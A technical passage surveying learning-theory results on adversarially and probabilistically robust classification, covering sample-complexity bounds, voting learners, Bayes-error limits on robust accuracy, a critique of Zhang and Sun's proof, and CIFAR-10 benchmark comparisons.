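Theorem 10 of Raman and colleagues bounds the risk of a learner that minimises the worst-case loss on its training data, which is what adversarial training tries to do. With on the order of V/(ρ²η²) training inputs, again apart from a logarithm, the learner's risk at tolerance ρ is at most η above the lowest adversarial risk in the family. This holds for any noise distribution r on the ball, and the learner doesn't need to know r. But r must not depend on the trained network, because someone who picked r after training could concentrate it on a single error.

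The bound must go to infinity as ρ goes to zero, because proper learning can fail completely at ρ = 0. The tolerance that the theorem guarantees shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes a hundred times as many inputs. With the counting argument above, the number of inputs grows only as ln(1/ρ), so reducing ρ from 1% to one in a million would at most triple it (own calculation).

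The theorem's benchmark is a more serious weakness than the amount of data it requires. If no ResNet-18 can withstand attacks much better than the best one in PRBench, the theorem guarantees only that about half of all CIFAR-10 images pass, although the PRBench network passed on 82% at ρ = 0.01.

### Votes of several classifiers

In 2026, Montasser (*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*) and Hanneke and Shaeiri (*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*) independently proved that an improper learner needs no more data for adversarial robustness than for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Montasser proved it for families in which some classifier has zero adversarial risk, and Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved it without that assumption. The earlier bound, from 2019, could be exponential in the VC dimension V.

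Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner draws random subsets of the training data, keeping each example with probability 1/2. It finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss on each subset and combines these classifiers by a vote. Each classifier may have errors close to a new input, but an adversary has to find a single perturbation that fools about half of them. In the hard family, no two classifiers share an extra piece, so a vote among three different classifiers removes those errors.

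The family in Robey and colleagues' proposition has VC dimension 1, so a vote can learn it from a constant number of inputs even at ρ = 0. The gap they found therefore comes from choosing a single classifier from the family. A vote also improves on Theorem 10. An input that is adversarially robust counts as robust at every tolerance, so with about V/η² inputs the vote's risk is within η of the lowest adversarial risk for every ρ and every r at once (own calculation). Neither paper compares the vote with the best classifier at the same positive tolerance.

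The vote saves data but requires more computation. Montasser's method trains a number of classifiers proportional to the dual VC dimension, which measures how richly single points can divide the family. For many natural families this dimension is similar to V, but it can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 for V = 10. Montasser also proved that for some families, a learner that trains fewer classifiers can fail however much data it has.

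Another relaxation is to compare the learner with the best classifier at a slightly larger perturbation radius ε, as in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025). Relaxing ρ slightly allows fully proper learning, but Hanneke and Shaeiri report that relaxing ε does not in general, even for families of VC dimension 1.

### The limit set by ambiguous inputs

If an image shows a cat with probability 70% and a dog with probability 30%, the best possible answer is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of such unavoidable errors. It limits robust accuracy more severely than clean accuracy, because a robust classifier must also give one answer throughout a ball that may contain inputs of several classes. Zhang and Sun gave a bound for adversarial robustness in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) and extended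 it to probabilistic robustness in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024). The score in the later paper covers all inputs and, like the repaired loss, counts clean errors as failures.

For uniform noise in the maximum norm, their bound says that no classifier's score can exceed the best attainable adversarial accuracy at the smaller radius

ε(1 − (2ρ)^(1/d)).

As ρ rises from 0 to 1/2, this radius falls from ε to zero, so the accuracy limit rises from the adversarial limit towards the clean one. The table gives the radius as a multiple of ε (own calculation).

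| Dimension d | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 784 | 0.0050 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| 3,072 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

In two dimensions, the tolerance ρ has a large effect on the accuracy limit. But for a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 2/255, the smaller radius at ρ = 0.1 is about a thousandth of a brightness step, so the limit is nearly the same as for clean accuracy. The best classifiers in the Gaussian problem behave similarly.

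The published proof has a gap. Zhang and Sun argue that the best classifier must agree everywhere with the majority of its own answers nearby, but they hold those answers fixed while changing the classifier that produces them. They conclude that the best classifier makes no errors within the smaller radius of any input that passes, which is false in general. Suppose the only input is at 0 on a line, with ε = 1 and ρ = 0.01. A classifier that is wrong only between 0.01 and 0.03 has a failure probability of exactly 1%, so it gets a perfect score. Its nearest error is 0.01 away, although the smaller radius is 0.98 (own calculation).

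The bound still holds, by a different proof (own calculation). If a classifier labels two passing inputs differently, every point in the overlap of their balls is an error for at least one of them, so the overlap fills at most 2ρ of a ball. The two inputs must then be at least twice the smaller radius apart. A new classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest passing input keeps the old labels of all passing inputs and has no errors closer to them than the smaller radius. Its adversarial accuracy at any radius below that is therefore at least the old classifier's probabilistic score.

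Replacing each answer with a majority vote over nearby points improved the score in all twelve of Zhang and Sun's comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points with 100 draws per vote. They claim that it always does, but voting can also make a classifier less robust. Suppose a classifier in the plane is right only on a square around the input that fills 90% of the square ball. The input passes at ρ = 0.1. Voting shrinks the region where the classifier is right, most of all at the corners, and raises the failure probability from 10% to 49% (own calculation).

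### Why networks exceed the estimated limit

Zhang and Sun estimated the limits for four data sets at ρ = 0.1. On Moons, a simple synthetic set, the clean, probabilistic and adversarial limits differed by at most 7%. On Chan, where the classes are more finely interleaved, the probabilistic limit was more than 20% below the clean one. On the two image sets, the probabilistic limit was close to the clean limit and more than 27% above the adversarial one.

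The accuracy limit on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is higher than Zhang and Sun estimated. They place a network trained with CVaR, which scored 90.63%, only 0.2% below the limit, which would then be about 91%. In a later result from PRBench, ViT-Large trained on uniform noise passed on 96.0% of all test images at ρ = 0.01 and about four times the radius, which is normally a much harder test.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the true probabilities of the labels. The error is probably in the estimate of those probabilities. Zhang and Sun estimate them with soft labels, which record how likely each class is for an image, for instance as the share of people who choose it. They note that people disagree about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But the benchmark scores a network against one recorded label per image. If people sometimes misread a small image whose recorded label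 is right, their disagreement makes the task look more ambiguous than it is.

No correction of the 2024 bound seems to have appeared. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the soft-label method, but only for two-class problems, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.
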